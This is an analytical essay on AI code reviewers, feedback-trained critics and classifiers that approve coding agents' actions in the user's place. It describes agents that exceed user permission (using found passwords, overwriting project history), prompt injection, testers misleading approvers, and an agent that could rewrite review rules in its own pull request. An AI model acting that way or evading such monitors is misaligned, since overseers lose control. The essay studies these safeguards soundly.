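Large changes are especially difficult to review. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues combined precision and recall into one score out of 100, which was almost 28 points lower for changes of at least 1,000 lines than for changes of up to 50 lines. Nearly all of the drop came from lower recall. The true drop may be larger, because the model that judged the reviewers can also miss things in a long diff.

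These figures are partly out of date. OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* now recommends a written review prompt with GPT-5.5, a newer model than either of those Trębacz and her co-authors described.

### The second critic from OpenHands

When OpenHands released its scoring critic in March 2026, it announced a second layer that would catch problems in the code change itself, such as violations of a project's conventions. Wang and Smith presented this layer two months later, but they describe a prompted reviewer rather than a newly trained critic. The reviewer follows written instructions covering ten kinds of problem, and each project can add its own instructions. It reads these additions from the pull request under review, so an agent could in principle change the rules for reviewing its own work.

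A separate QA agent runs the software and tries out the changed behaviour, for example by opening a page in a browser. If the pull request mentioned "newest first", this agent could find the fault in the order list even if no one had written a test for it.

Wang and Smith report that the reviewer's precision on one of OpenHands' own repositories is approaching that of human reviewers. But they count a pull request with no suggestions as having perfect precision. If the reviewer made no suggestions on 40 of 100 pull requests and developers adopted half of its suggestions on each of the other 60, its average precision would be 70%, not 50%.

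The recall figure is the share of all adopted suggestions that came from the automated reviewer instead of a person. The automated reviewer usually comments first, so it gets credit for faults that a person would have found a few hours later. Faults that neither mentions don't count.

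## Do reviewers improve by learning from developers' reactions?

Developers' reactions to an AI reviewer's comments could help improve the reviewer. Suppose the shop owner has dismissed the comment about the short variable name `o` ten times. The company behind the reviewer could retrain the model on such reactions, which would change its weights. It could instead leave the model unchanged and train a second, smaller one to remove comments that developers are likely to ignore. Or it could add an instruction to the reviewer's prompt, such as "Don't comment on short variable names in this repository."

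Retraining could probably teach a reviewer the most, but it means training on customers' private code. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason the software company Atlassian doesn't retrain its reviewer, Rovo Dev, which relies on a second model instead. Bugbot, the reviewer from the AI coding company Cursor, adapts through its prompt.

### Bugbot's learned rules

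Cursor announced learned rules for Bugbot in April 2026. According to Zhao, in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, they work like this:

1. Bugbot collects three signals from merged pull requests. A downvote marks one of its comments as unhelpful, a reply may explain what was wrong with it, and a human reviewer's comment may point out something Bugbot missed.
2. It turns these signals into candidate rules and evaluates them on new pull requests.
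3. If enough evidence accumulates for a candidate, Bugbot can make the rule active. Only then does it influence reviews.
4. If an active rule keeps attracting negative reactions, Bugbot can disable it. Users can also edit or delete rules.

In the shop, a colleague might comment that every list puts the newest entry first. If that became an active rule, Bugbot could flag a list that breaks it even when the pull request doesn't mention the order.

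A learned rule changes the model's instructions but not its weights. It takes effect immediately, applies only where it's wanted, and is easy to read and delete. But it can only guide how the model uses abilities it already has. If a model can't trace a value through ten files, telling it to do so won't help much.

Cursor says that developers resolved 52% of the bugs Bugbot reported when it left beta in July 2025, and 78.13% by April 2026. This increase isn't evidence that learned rules work, because Zhao attributes all of it to offline experiments, in which Cursor's engineers changed Bugbot and kept the changes that raised the resolution rate. *Building a better Bugbot* (Kaplan, 2026) reports 40 major experiments by January 2026. The largest gains came from letting Bugbot choose which parts of the code to investigate.

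Zhao does not compare reviews with and without learned rules. More than 110,000 repositories had enabled learning, but Bugbot had generated only about 44,000 rules, so most of those repositories probably had none yet.

Explicit reactions may also be scarce. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) found that developers at Google clicked a feedback button on only about 10% of automated review comments.

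### What becomes of a learned rule

A smaller system provides better evidence about rules. In *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production*, Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues (2026) studied Kleene, a reviewer they built and run at the Japanese company GA technologies. A model drafts Kleene's rules from old human review comments, using only those that made a point another model failed to raise by itself.

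Over 65 days, 464 rules could have influenced at least one review. Kleene cited 259 of them (56%) in at least one draft comment. 195 (42%) produced a comment that Kleene didn't withhold, and 94 (20%) produced one followed by a recorded code change. The unused rules aren't necessarily bad, since the logs don't show whether Kleene ever reviewed a change they applied to.

Counting how often a reviewer cites a rule is also a poor way to judge the rule. Asada and colleagues first picked a pair of comments for each of 12 rules, then read the other 79 comments that cited those rules. Of these, 45 asked for no change, including 27 that said the rule did apply. In one such case, the developer had already left a note to remove some duplicated code later. A system that promotes rules as evidence accumulates needs to distinguish comments that asked for no change from those that led to a fix, and Zhao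 doesn't explain how Bugbot does this.

The rules also contained a lot that no human reviewer had written. Asada and colleagues examined 56 clauses cited as reasons in Kleene's comments. Only 2 were explicit in the original discussion, 38 added to something in it, and 16 had no identifiable source there. For example, the shop owner's comment "newest first, please" might become a rule that also limits the length of every list.

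Such additions may still be useful, though past feedback can add false alarms as well as help find faults. In a small test with ten faulty changes, a model fully identified the fault in three without guidance, in eight with the original human comments, and in all ten with the extracted rules. The difference between eight and ten could easily be chance. In five other changes, an exception stated in the rule applied, so the model should not have requested a change. It did so once without guidance, four times with the human comments, and twice with the rules.

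### Atlassian's comment ranker

Rovo Dev uses a general model to write comments based on the diff, the pull request's description and any linked task. In the version that Tantithamthavorn and colleagues describe, this model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Another general model checks whether the comments fit the code. A small trained model, the comment ranker, then estimates how likely a developer is to act on each comment, and Rovo Dev posts only those that score above a threshold.

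Atlassian trained the ranker on comments the reviewer had made on Atlassian's own code, each labelled by whether the code's author later changed the line. The first version learned from about 10,000 comments from a limited set of repositories. When Atlassian extended the reviewer to all its repositories, the resolution rate fell from about 40% to about 33%. It returned to about 40% after Atlassian retrained the ranker on roughly 53,000 comments from the wider set. This is fairly good evidence that developers' reactions can improve a reviewer's output, although it compares different periods rather than two groups at the same time.

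But the ranker reads only the text of a comment, so it can't check whether the comment is true. "The list starts with the oldest order" gets the same score whether or not it is true. The ranker can still learn which kinds of comment developers tend to act on. That probably explains why it kept working when Atlassian replaced GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model that writes the comments.

More recently, Atlassian has also put its customers' past reviews into the prompt. For each new pull request, Rovo Dev looks for a similar past task in the same repository and gives the model the old diff and the discussion about it. Atlassian's *Code Reviewer already knew the rules. We gave it history* reports an experiment from March 2026 in which developers resolved 41.90% of comments generated with this history and 31.92% of those generated without it.

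The size of that gain is uncertain. Only pull requests with a similar past task can receive the history, and Atlassian doesn't say whether it limited the control group in the same way. Teams that carefully link their code to tasks may also act on comments more often.

### What counts as resolved?

Cursor and Atlassian measure resolution differently. When a pull request is merged, Cursor uses a language model to judge whether the author fixed the reported bug in the final code. Kaplan says the team checked examples from internal pull requests with their authors and found that the model was nearly always right, but he gives no figures. *What Types of Code Review Comments Do Developers Most Frequently Resolve?* (Goldman, Lin and colleagues, 2025) counts an Atlassian comment as resolved if a later commit modifies the exact line it was attached to.

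If the owner adds `reverse=True` to the sorting line, both methods count the comment about the order as resolved. If the owner responds to "there are no tests" by adding a test in a new file, Atlassian's method doesn't count that comment as resolved. Atlassian's method also counts a comment as resolved if the owner rewrites the line for an unrelated reason. Bugbot's 78% and Atlassian's 40% are therefore weak evidence of which reviewer is better.

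Within Atlassian, the comparison with people is more informative. In one week of July 2025, developers resolved 38.7% of Rovo Dev's comments and 44.45% of comments by human reviewers. Goldman and colleagues broke down the rate for 4,000 AI comments by type:

| Type of comment | Resolution rate |
|---|---|
| Readability | 43.3% |
| Bugs | 41.9% |
| Maintainability | 36.2% |
| Design | 28.6% |

A comment about a confusing name was slightly more likely to count as resolved than one about a bug. Design comments may count as resolved less often partly because they require more work, and partly because the fix is often outside the commented line. If a company trains a filter on these outcomes, the filter may learn to remove design comments even when they're right.

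Developers initially left 48% of the reported bugs unresolved. Zhao treats these as false positives, but some may have been "Won't fix" cases.

Developers can also change code just to get rid of a comment. Renaming `o` to `order` takes a few seconds, which may be less trouble than arguing about it. Cursor's *Bugbot Learned Rules and MCP Support* announced a button that applies several of Bugbot's fixes at once. Making fixes easier to accept also makes acceptance weaker evidence that the developer thought the comment was right.

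### A higher rate with fewer faults caught

The resolution rate also ignores every fault that the reviewer doesn't mention. Suppose two reviewers examine the same 100 pull requests, which contain 60 faults:

| | Quiet reviewer | Thorough reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Comments posted | 20 | 80 |
| Comments developers act on | 16 | 40 |
| Resolution rate | 80% | 50% |
| Faults caught | 10 | 32 |
| Recall | 17% | 53% |

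The other comments that developers act on, six from the quiet reviewer and eight from the thorough one, are about names and formatting. The quiet reviewer has a much higher resolution rate, but it misses 50 of the 60 faults.

Whether a team should prefer the quiet or the thorough reviewer depends on how much time a fault would waste. If, as before, each comment takes 5 minutes to check and each false alarm wastes another 10, and every ignored comment counts as a false alarm, the quiet reviewer takes up 140 minutes of the team's time and the thorough one 800. The thorough reviewer catches 22 more faults for the extra 660 minutes, so it's the better choice if an average fault would waste more than 30 minutes.

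A company can raise its reviewer's resolution rate by making the reviewer post fewer comments. Cursor seems to have avoided this. According to Kaplan, Bugbot went from 0.4 to 0.7 reported bugs per review while its resolution rate rose from 52% to over 70%, so the number of resolved bugs per pull request more than doubled, from about 0.2 to 0.5. With past reviews in its prompt, Rovo Dev posted slightly fewer comments (2.11 per review instead of 2.28), but the number resolved still rose from about 0.73 to 0.88. Companies should report these counts alongside the rate, although the counts don't include faults the reviewer missed.

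Of the three signals behind Bugbot's learned rules, only human reviewers' comments can show that Bugbot missed something. Those comments may become rarer as AI review spreads. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues found an average of 2.87 human comments on pull requests where Rovo Dev had commented, compared with 4.45 on the others. They interpret this as a lighter workload for reviewers, but it could also mean that people look less closely once an AI reviewer has commented. In that case, the AI reviewer would get less information about the problems it misses.

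### Field studies by outsiders

Cursor compared Bugbot with five competitors on public repositories and put it first by almost 15 percentage points. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, got a different order. They examined 54,713 comments by three reviewers in 341 popular Python repositories and counted a comment as resolved if someone had marked its discussion as resolved on GitHub:

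| Reviewer | Cursor's figure | Cynthia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 78.13% | 67.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | 46.69% | 72.9% |
| OpenAI Codex | 45.07% | 54.8% |

Copilot may lead the second column because of what it comments on. Only 18% of its resolved comments were about functional defects, compared with 88% for Cursor and Codex. Many of Copilot's other resolved comments were about documentation or alternative ways to write the code. So Copilot might have the highest rate without being the best at finding bugs.

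Marking a discussion as resolved is also a noisy signal. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 unresolved discussions in which a developer had replied. In 114 of them (24%), the developer had accepted the comment. Where developers disagreed, the most common explanations were that the code was intentional or that the reviewer was wrong. The study gives December 2023 as its cut-off for pull requests, which is long before Bugbot's launch. The date must be a mistake, and it's unclear which versions of the reviewers the results describe.

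The strongest predictor of resolution in this study was whether the comment included code the developer could apply directly. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) finds such code in 57% of review conversations started by AI agents and 21% of those started by people. A reviewer could plausibly raise its resolution rate by offering ready-made fixes, without finding any more faults.

Reviewers look much worse when judged by developers' replies than by resolution rates. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, studied 31,073 CodeRabbit comments that developers had replied to. Developers accepted 36.4% of them and rejected 56.3%, and the rest led to a discussion. But only about 9% of CodeRabbit's comments in these projects received a reply. Developers who agree with a comment may just fix the code without replying, so 56.3% is probably higher than the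 rejection rate for all comments.

Lin and colleagues also trained small models on these replies to predict which comments developers would reject, much as Atlassian's ranker does. The best model had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 76%, compared with 64% for large models given only a prompt. Predicting that developers would reject every comment would score 72%, if the F1 score refers to rejections and the test data had the same share of rejections as the replies overall. The models may have learned something from the replies, but perhaps not enough for a useful filter.

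### Tests with known bugs

Benchmarks with known bugs can measure how many bugs a reviewer misses, which resolution rates leave out. *CR-Bench-v2* shows the contrast between the two invented reviewers in real systems. Language models judged 78.0% of the comments by Google's Gemini Code Assist to be useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known defects, while the best systems found about a third. GPT-5-mini found almost the same share of defects as GPT-5.2 when both could revise their own reviews, but its share of useful comments was 17 percentage points lower. These usefulness scores are models' judgements rather than records of what developers did, but they also leave out missed bugs.

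Newer models do much better on another benchmark. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 review tasks from 98 open-source repositories and 800 from private repositories at one large company. Each task came from a bug that people had found and fixed, traced back to the pull request that introduced it. The AI reviewer could explore the whole repository but wasn't told that there was a bug. It passed a task if at least two of three AI judges decided that one of its five most important findings matched the bug.

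Claude Opus 5 caught 71.9% of the open-source bugs. It found 79.6% of those that human reviewers had caught before the merge and 64.2% of those that the original review had missed and people discovered only afterwards. The test doesn't penalise false alarms, though, so a reviewer can pass with one correct finding and four wrong ones.

Five months earlier, the best result was 47.7%, from Claude Opus 4.6. A company could therefore have improved its reviewer a great deal just by switching to a newer model. If a commercial reviewer's figures rose over the same months, it is hard to attribute the rise to learning from developers' reactions.

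The results were up to 25.5% lower on the private repositories. Yang and colleagues attribute part of the drop to bugs that a reviewer can't recognise from the diff without knowing the project. Learned rules might help most with such bugs, since the rules can record conventions that a general model can't know. A good test would be to run the same reviewer twice on known bugs, once with the rules it had learned from the repository before each bug appeared and once without them.

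## Can a model approve work in the user's place?

When a model only posts review comments, a wrong comment takes up some of the developer's time, but the developer still makes the final decision. If the model approves changes itself, its mistakes may become part of the project before anyone notices them. The OpenHands survival critic, for example, accepts many segments whose code users went on to change. If it made the final decision, that code would enter the project as the agent wrote it.

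A model can approve the changes that seem safest and leave the rest to people. Meta and Anthropic already use models this way. Approving an agent's individual actions is a different task, because the model judges whether each action is safe and permitted rather than whether the finished code is good.

### How Meta merges changes without a reviewer

Meta's RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) approves and merges some code changes without human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* describes the steps for changes written by AI agents:

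1. RADAR checks where the change comes from. Meta's agents often work from a runbook, a prepared prompt for one type of task, such as removing unused code. A runbook qualifies only if its changes caused no production incidents in the past 60 days and people rarely reverted or rejected them. Some code is off limits, including code subject to financial reporting rules.
2. A machine-learned model, the Diff Risk Score, predicts how likely the change is to cause a production incident. The change normally has to be among the safest 20%, or the safest 50% if its runbook has a good record.
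3. A language model reads the change and looks for preset signs of safety, such as added tests, and of risk, such as logic errors. It approves the change only if every part falls into a safe category and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10.
4. RADAR merges the change after a delay, during which a person can still reject it.

By default, only the safest 5% of changes written by people qualify. RADAR can let the author merge such a change immediately and have someone review it later, or waive the review if the change passes stricter checks. When changes come from a fixed script that involves no language model, Meta vets the script once instead of running an AI review on each change.

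Only the risk score resembles a learned critic, and it predicts incidents rather than approvals. The language model follows written criteria. Human reactions matter mainly in the first step, where a runbook that people keep rejecting becomes ineligible.

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. People reverted the merged changes at one third the rate of changes outside RADAR, and the merged changes caused production incidents at one fiftieth the rate.

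### Why the incident rates aren't comparable

RADAR is designed to pick changes that would rarely cause an incident no matter who reviewed them, so the fiftyfold difference doesn't mean that it reviews code fifty times better than people do.

A rough calculation shows how strong this effect can be. In the Meta paper's example of the risk score's performance, flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If 10 out of 1,000 changes cause an incident, the 100 flagged changes include six of them and the other 900 include four. The incident rate is then 6% among flagged changes and 0.44% among the rest, a 13.5-fold difference from sorting alone. RADAR's limits are usually much stricter, and it adds several other filters, so selection could plausibly explain most or even all of the fiftyfold difference.

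The denominator of RADAR's incident rate also includes about 200,000 changes that it reviewed but didn't merge. If none of these reached production, while every change in the comparison group did, a fair comparison would put RADAR's rate at about one thirty-first of that group's.

A note about the incidents gives better evidence. Domain experts examined all of them, and the note seems to mean that they thought a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any. If that's right, human review would have prevented few incidents among these changes. But the experts were judging in hindsight, and the note is only one sentence long.

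Meta could measure the effect directly by sending a random sample of eligible changes to human reviewers and comparing the results. Incidents are rare, so the sample would have to be large, but RADAR has handled as many as 25,000 changes in a day.

Even a fair comparison of incident rates would miss many faults that users care about. For example, the shop's order list starts with the oldest order, but the page loads and nothing crashes. RADAR could merge many such changes without affecting its incident rate.

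Developers benefit from faster review. The median time changes spent waiting for and undergoing review was 35% lower with RADAR than with human review. The Meta paper also reports that the time until a change closes fell by over 330%, which can't be right as stated because no time can fall by more than 100%.

### How the Claude Code team divides review

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, writes about 90% of its own code. According to Anthropic's Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, the team wants to merge most pull requests with at most one person involved, who can be the author, without increasing reverts or incidents.

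Most changes go through at least one AI review before anyone asks a person to look at them. Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the diff without seeing the first agent's conversation. Once a pull request is open, several agents search for bugs and others vote on each finding, while a separate review covers security. Any open finding from the bug review or the security review blocks the merge.

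A classifier then decides how many people have to approve the change. @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese summary of the team's article, gives examples for each level of risk:

| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions that the team can switch off | None, if the automated reviews pass |
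| Medium | Ordinary product changes, caching, the automatic updater, system prompts | One |
| High | The riskiest code and a few special cases | Two |

A second classifier can flag a change for human review even when the risk level doesn't require it. The team expects whoever merges a small or medium change to fix it if it causes problems.

From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. The total number of reverts may still have risen. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, there would have been 20% more reverts. The team has also changed many parts of its process, so the figures don't measure how well the classifier decides which changes can merge without human approval. @IT adds that the team has no mechanism yet to automatically tighten approval when reverts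 or incidents rise. The team's engineers want one before they let more changes merge without human approval.

The team uses feedback mostly to test its reviewer. It collects pull requests that caused incidents or had to be reverted, and engineers who know the code confirm what the bug was. The team then scores the reviewer on this collection to see whether a new prompt, tool or model improves it. The team also sorts the reviewer's comments by whether people fixed the problem, called the comment wrong, said the behaviour was intentional, or decided it was fine. This is a sensible use of developers' reactions, but it doesn't train the model on them.

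Taking people out of the process can also lead to long review loops, because an agent tends to act on every comment it receives, including the trivial ones, and each fix leads to another review. One pull request went through more than 50 rounds overnight. About 59% of the passages the reviewer kept flagging had been there since the first round, so the reviewer was mostly finding old problems a few at a time. After the team changed its rules for repeat reviews, the average number of reviews before a pull request passed fell from 2.08 to 1.32.

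Anthropic has moved its commercial product in the same direction. When it launched its reviewer in March 2026, it wrote in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that approving pull requests was "still a human call". By November, it was offering Claude Approvals in beta as part of a set of agents called Claude Ship. Claude Approvals follows a policy that the customer's team writes and stores in the repository, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026). The policy can allow approval of routine changes and require a person for others. If the policy allows it and GitHub's automatic merging is on, a change can be merged without any person touching it, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026).

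Anthropic warns that Claude Ship may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities, and recommends that most customers start in observe-only mode. This lets a team compare the model's decisions with its own before relying on them. But if the team's reviewers approve nearly everything without reading it, a model that does the same will seem to perform very well.

### Approving single actions

Coding agents used to ask the user for approval before many of their actions. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI introduced Auto-review and Anthropic introduced auto mode, which let a model give or refuse approval in the user's place.

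Neither system would have checked the work on the shop's order list. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can edit the project's files and run local commands. Auto-review only reviews requests to do something outside the sandbox, such as accessing the network. Claude Code's auto mode allows edits to files inside the project without calling its classifier, because users can review those edits later. Both systems therefore depend on a person or a critic to check the finished change.

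*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, illustrates how a model can approve actions in the user's place with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Auto-review uses a general model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, to judge each action based on what the user wanted, the environment, a security policy and the action's likely effects.

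According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier in auto mode deliberately receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved by claiming that the user has already agreed. Leaving out the results of the agent's actions protects against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in a file or web page. The drawback is that the classifier sometimes can't determine where a detail came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123", for example, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that name or made it up.

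The classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic published these details, works in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and errs on the side of blocking. If the answer is to block the action, the second stage reviews the same information with more careful reasoning. A fixed template sets out how to judge what an action does and whether the user authorised it. The default policy has more than 20 rules about what to block, such as mass deletion of stored data, and users can add their own.

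Both approvers therefore follow written policies, and neither company describes training them on users' approvals.

### How often the approvers are wrong

Both companies tested whether their approvers block dangerous actions. The test cases differ too much for a direct comparison between the two:

| Approver | Dangerous actions tested | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-review | Synthetic cases of an overeager agent | 9.7% |
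| Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% |
| Auto mode | 52 real actions by an overeager agent | 17% |
| Auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |

An overeager agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user allowed, for example by using a password it found. The 0.7% figure covers only injections that try to run an attacker's code or leak data. Auto-review missed 9.8% when destructive deletions and data tampering were included, although Trębacz and colleagues say most of the missed cases weren't serious.

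The 17% is the only figure in the table that comes from real dangerous actions. It is about nine of the 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. An employee denied each of the 52 actions or somebody flagged it later, so the sample leaves out any dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The classifier may have missed a larger share of those.

Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees. To get this rate so low, Anthropic accepted missing more overeager actions. The first stage alone misses only 6.6% of overeager actions, but it blocks 8.5% of harmless ones. A false alarm usually does little harm because the agent looks for another way to do the task. Auto mode hands control back to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session.

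In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, if a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" and the agent overwrites the project's history, the classifier can identify the action as destructive but wrongly treat the request as permission. Judging consent is hard for much the same reason as judging whether an export button belongs on an orders page, because the user's request often doesn't make the answer clear. Anthropic tried changing the prompt, but every fix it found made the classifier worse overall.

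Auto-review's results on real actions mostly show how rarely it interrupts users. It approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests to leave the sandbox, but users had approved all of these requests, so a denial counts against it even when the user should have refused too.

Outside organisations, working with or for Anthropic, have also tested auto mode. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In a test by Trajectory Labs, no prompt injections succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models without auto mode, so the result mostly reflects the models' own resistance to such attacks.

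Both companies caution against relying on these systems too much. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and they don't consider it a defence against an agent that is strategically hiding its intentions. Such an agent could make a request that appears harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox. Anthropic considers auto mode a big improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all the checks, but arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reads every request. The company still recommends human review when an agent changes important production systems.

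### How carefully people approve

Few users seem to read every permission prompt carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the actions are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do object when they pay attention. A quarter of interactive sessions also start in a mode that skips permission prompts altogether.

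To test how well people notice danger, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. At one point in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no harmful effect.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
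| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

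The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose database is at risk. The figure for real users may well be higher than 13.6%, but it would have to be several times higher to match the classifier's. Approval fatigue, in which people stop reading the prompts because there are so many, would explain the drop during long sessions.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode, an AI model found serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested. This is weaker evidence because users chose the mode themselves and may use auto mode for different kinds of work.

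Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's plans in August 2026. The case for it depends heavily on this low human baseline, because a classifier that misses 17% of overeager actions could easily be an improvement on a tired user, though it would be a poor replacement for an attentive expert.

### What a critic would learn from approvals

If a critic were trained to imitate users' answers to permission prompts, it could agree with them 97% of the time by approving everything. A critic that did this would never stop a dangerous action.

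A model that imitates users more accurately could still be useless for safety. If it learned exactly how people like Anthropic's testers behave, it would estimate an 86% chance that the user would approve a dangerous command. With the usual threshold of 50%, it would approve every such command and do worse than the testers. It would also learn to predict approval more often late in a long session, when people are tired, although the commands are no safer then.

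Approvals contain some information about danger. The testers rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while ordinary users reject only about 3% of all prompts. Although these are different groups of people, the gap suggests that a model trained to imitate approvals might learn to rank actions by risk. A company could then block every action with a predicted rejection rate above, say, 10%. But it would need carefully checked examples to choose a sensible threshold, and it might be better to train the model directly on those examples.

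Merging a pull request usually involves more thought than clicking through a prompt, so labels from merges are probably better. But critics trained on them can still end up accepting nearly everything, as the OpenHands merge critics did.

A user's correction or deletion is stronger evidence than an approval because the user must have noticed something to make it. Reverts and incidents can reveal faults that the user overlooked at first. For dangers that are rare or that people routinely miss, developers can also plant faults, as OpenAI did for CriticGPT.

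## What does a critic trained on user feedback miss?

A critic trained on user feedback learns to predict what users will accept. Users can only reject faults they notice, so the critic may learn to accept the faults they usually overlook. Suppose a coding agent builds a page for a shop owner with a button that exports the customer list. The button works when the owner clicks it, but anyone who guesses the exported file's address can download the list. The owner merges the page and keeps every line of the code, so the button enters the critic's training data as a complete success.

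### Bad behaviour that goes with success

Wang and colleagues checked how each rubric relates to outcomes. They compared the success rate of segments where o3 had marked a behaviour as present with the rate for other segments. The table shows the differences in percentage points, with an asterisk where chance is an unlikely explanation:

| Rubric | Real sessions | SWE-bench | SWE-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
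| User asks to remove or revert work | −13* | – | – |
| Misunderstood intention | −5* | −25* | −16* |
| Insufficient analysis | −4* | −15* | −15* |
| Insufficient testing | −1 | −21* | −14* |
| Incomplete implementation | +1 | −21* | −21* |
| Scope creep | +4* | −2 | −5* |
| Risky actions without permission | +5* | +19 | 0 |
| Mistakes with files | +6* | −2 | −3 |
| Repeating a failed action | +6* | −20* | −19* |

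On the benchmarks, every agent behaviour with a clear difference in success goes with lower success. In real sessions, six of the 13 agent-behaviour rubrics have a clear difference, and four of those go with higher success. Insufficient testing goes with much lower success on the benchmarks but has no measurable association with success in real sessions. Wang and colleagues write that these behaviours "generally remain negatively associated with success" in real sessions, but eight of the 13 differences in their results are positive, some of them close to zero.

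The paper doesn't specify whether success in the real sessions means a merge or surviving code. Both are lenient standards. For survival, a segment counts as successful in this analysis if at least half of its lines survive.

There are several innocent explanations for the positive differences. A long, ambitious task gives an agent more chances to leave a stray file behind or add something extra, and users may especially want to keep the result. Users welcome some extra features, and they can repair a mistake later without removing most of the agent's lines. Under o3's instructions, pushing code to a project's main branch without consent counts as risky, but a user who gives an agent that much access may also be quick to merge its work. Wang and colleagues compared raw success rates, without adjusting for session length or task type, so we can't tell from their results which of these explanations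 apply.

I think these explanations probably account for most of the pattern. It's hard to see how deleting files without permission would make code better. But if risky actions are correlated with success, a critic trained only on the success label can predict success more accurately by scoring those actions slightly higher, even if they don't cause it.

This could cause problems when a program uses the score to choose among several attempts at one request. All the attempts have the same task, so a risky action no longer suggests a more ambitious task. A critic that learned to associate the two might still prefer the riskier attempt. Wang and colleagues don't report how risky actions affect the OpenHands critic's score, so it is unknown whether that critic does this.

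### Reading the rubrics separately

Developers can use the critic's rubric predictions as well as its success score. For example, a program could send any segment with a high predicted probability of risky actions to a person, even if its success score is good.

This would help, but the rubric predictions are far from perfect. Measured against o3's labels, the critic's AUC is 0.82 for risky actions and 0.75 for mistakes with files. If the scores for risky segments and for other segments follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.82 means the critic can catch about half of the risky segments while wrongly flagging 10% of the others. o3 marked risky actions in 4.4% of the test segments, so fewer than one in five of all the critic's flags would be right.

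The rubrics also cover only a set list of behaviours, and the security of the finished code is not on it. The "risky actions" rubric covers what the agent does during the session, such as changing a password. The unprotected customer list might fall under "any other fault", but the critic did no better than chance on that rubric (AUC 0.47), though the test included only 13 examples. Developers could add a security rubric, but they would then depend on the annotator to find security faults that users had missed.

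Training on rubrics doesn't correct the success label either, so the unprotected export still counts as a success. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the score alone could miss failures outside their list, and recommend that people check the critic's judgements.

### Faults that surface after the merge

Merge and survival labels describe the code at the moment of the merge, so a fault lowers survival only if users notice and correct it before then. If someone discovers a month later that the code lets strangers download the customer list, the labels stay the same unless the critic's developers change them.

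Many merges happen too quickly for much inspection. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that 57.7% of merged agent pull requests were merged within six minutes of creation. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) finds that agents' merged performance fixes took a median of 1.2 hours to merge. Some users will have read the code before the agent opened the pull request, so a fast merge doesn't prove carelessness, but it gives little evidence that anyone looked for security faults.

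*The Quiet Contributions* (2026) studied agents' "silent" pull requests, which receive no discussion, and found that their effect on security made no difference to whether projects accepted them. However, more than 98% caused no net change in the number of vulnerabilities, so projects had few harmful ones to reject.

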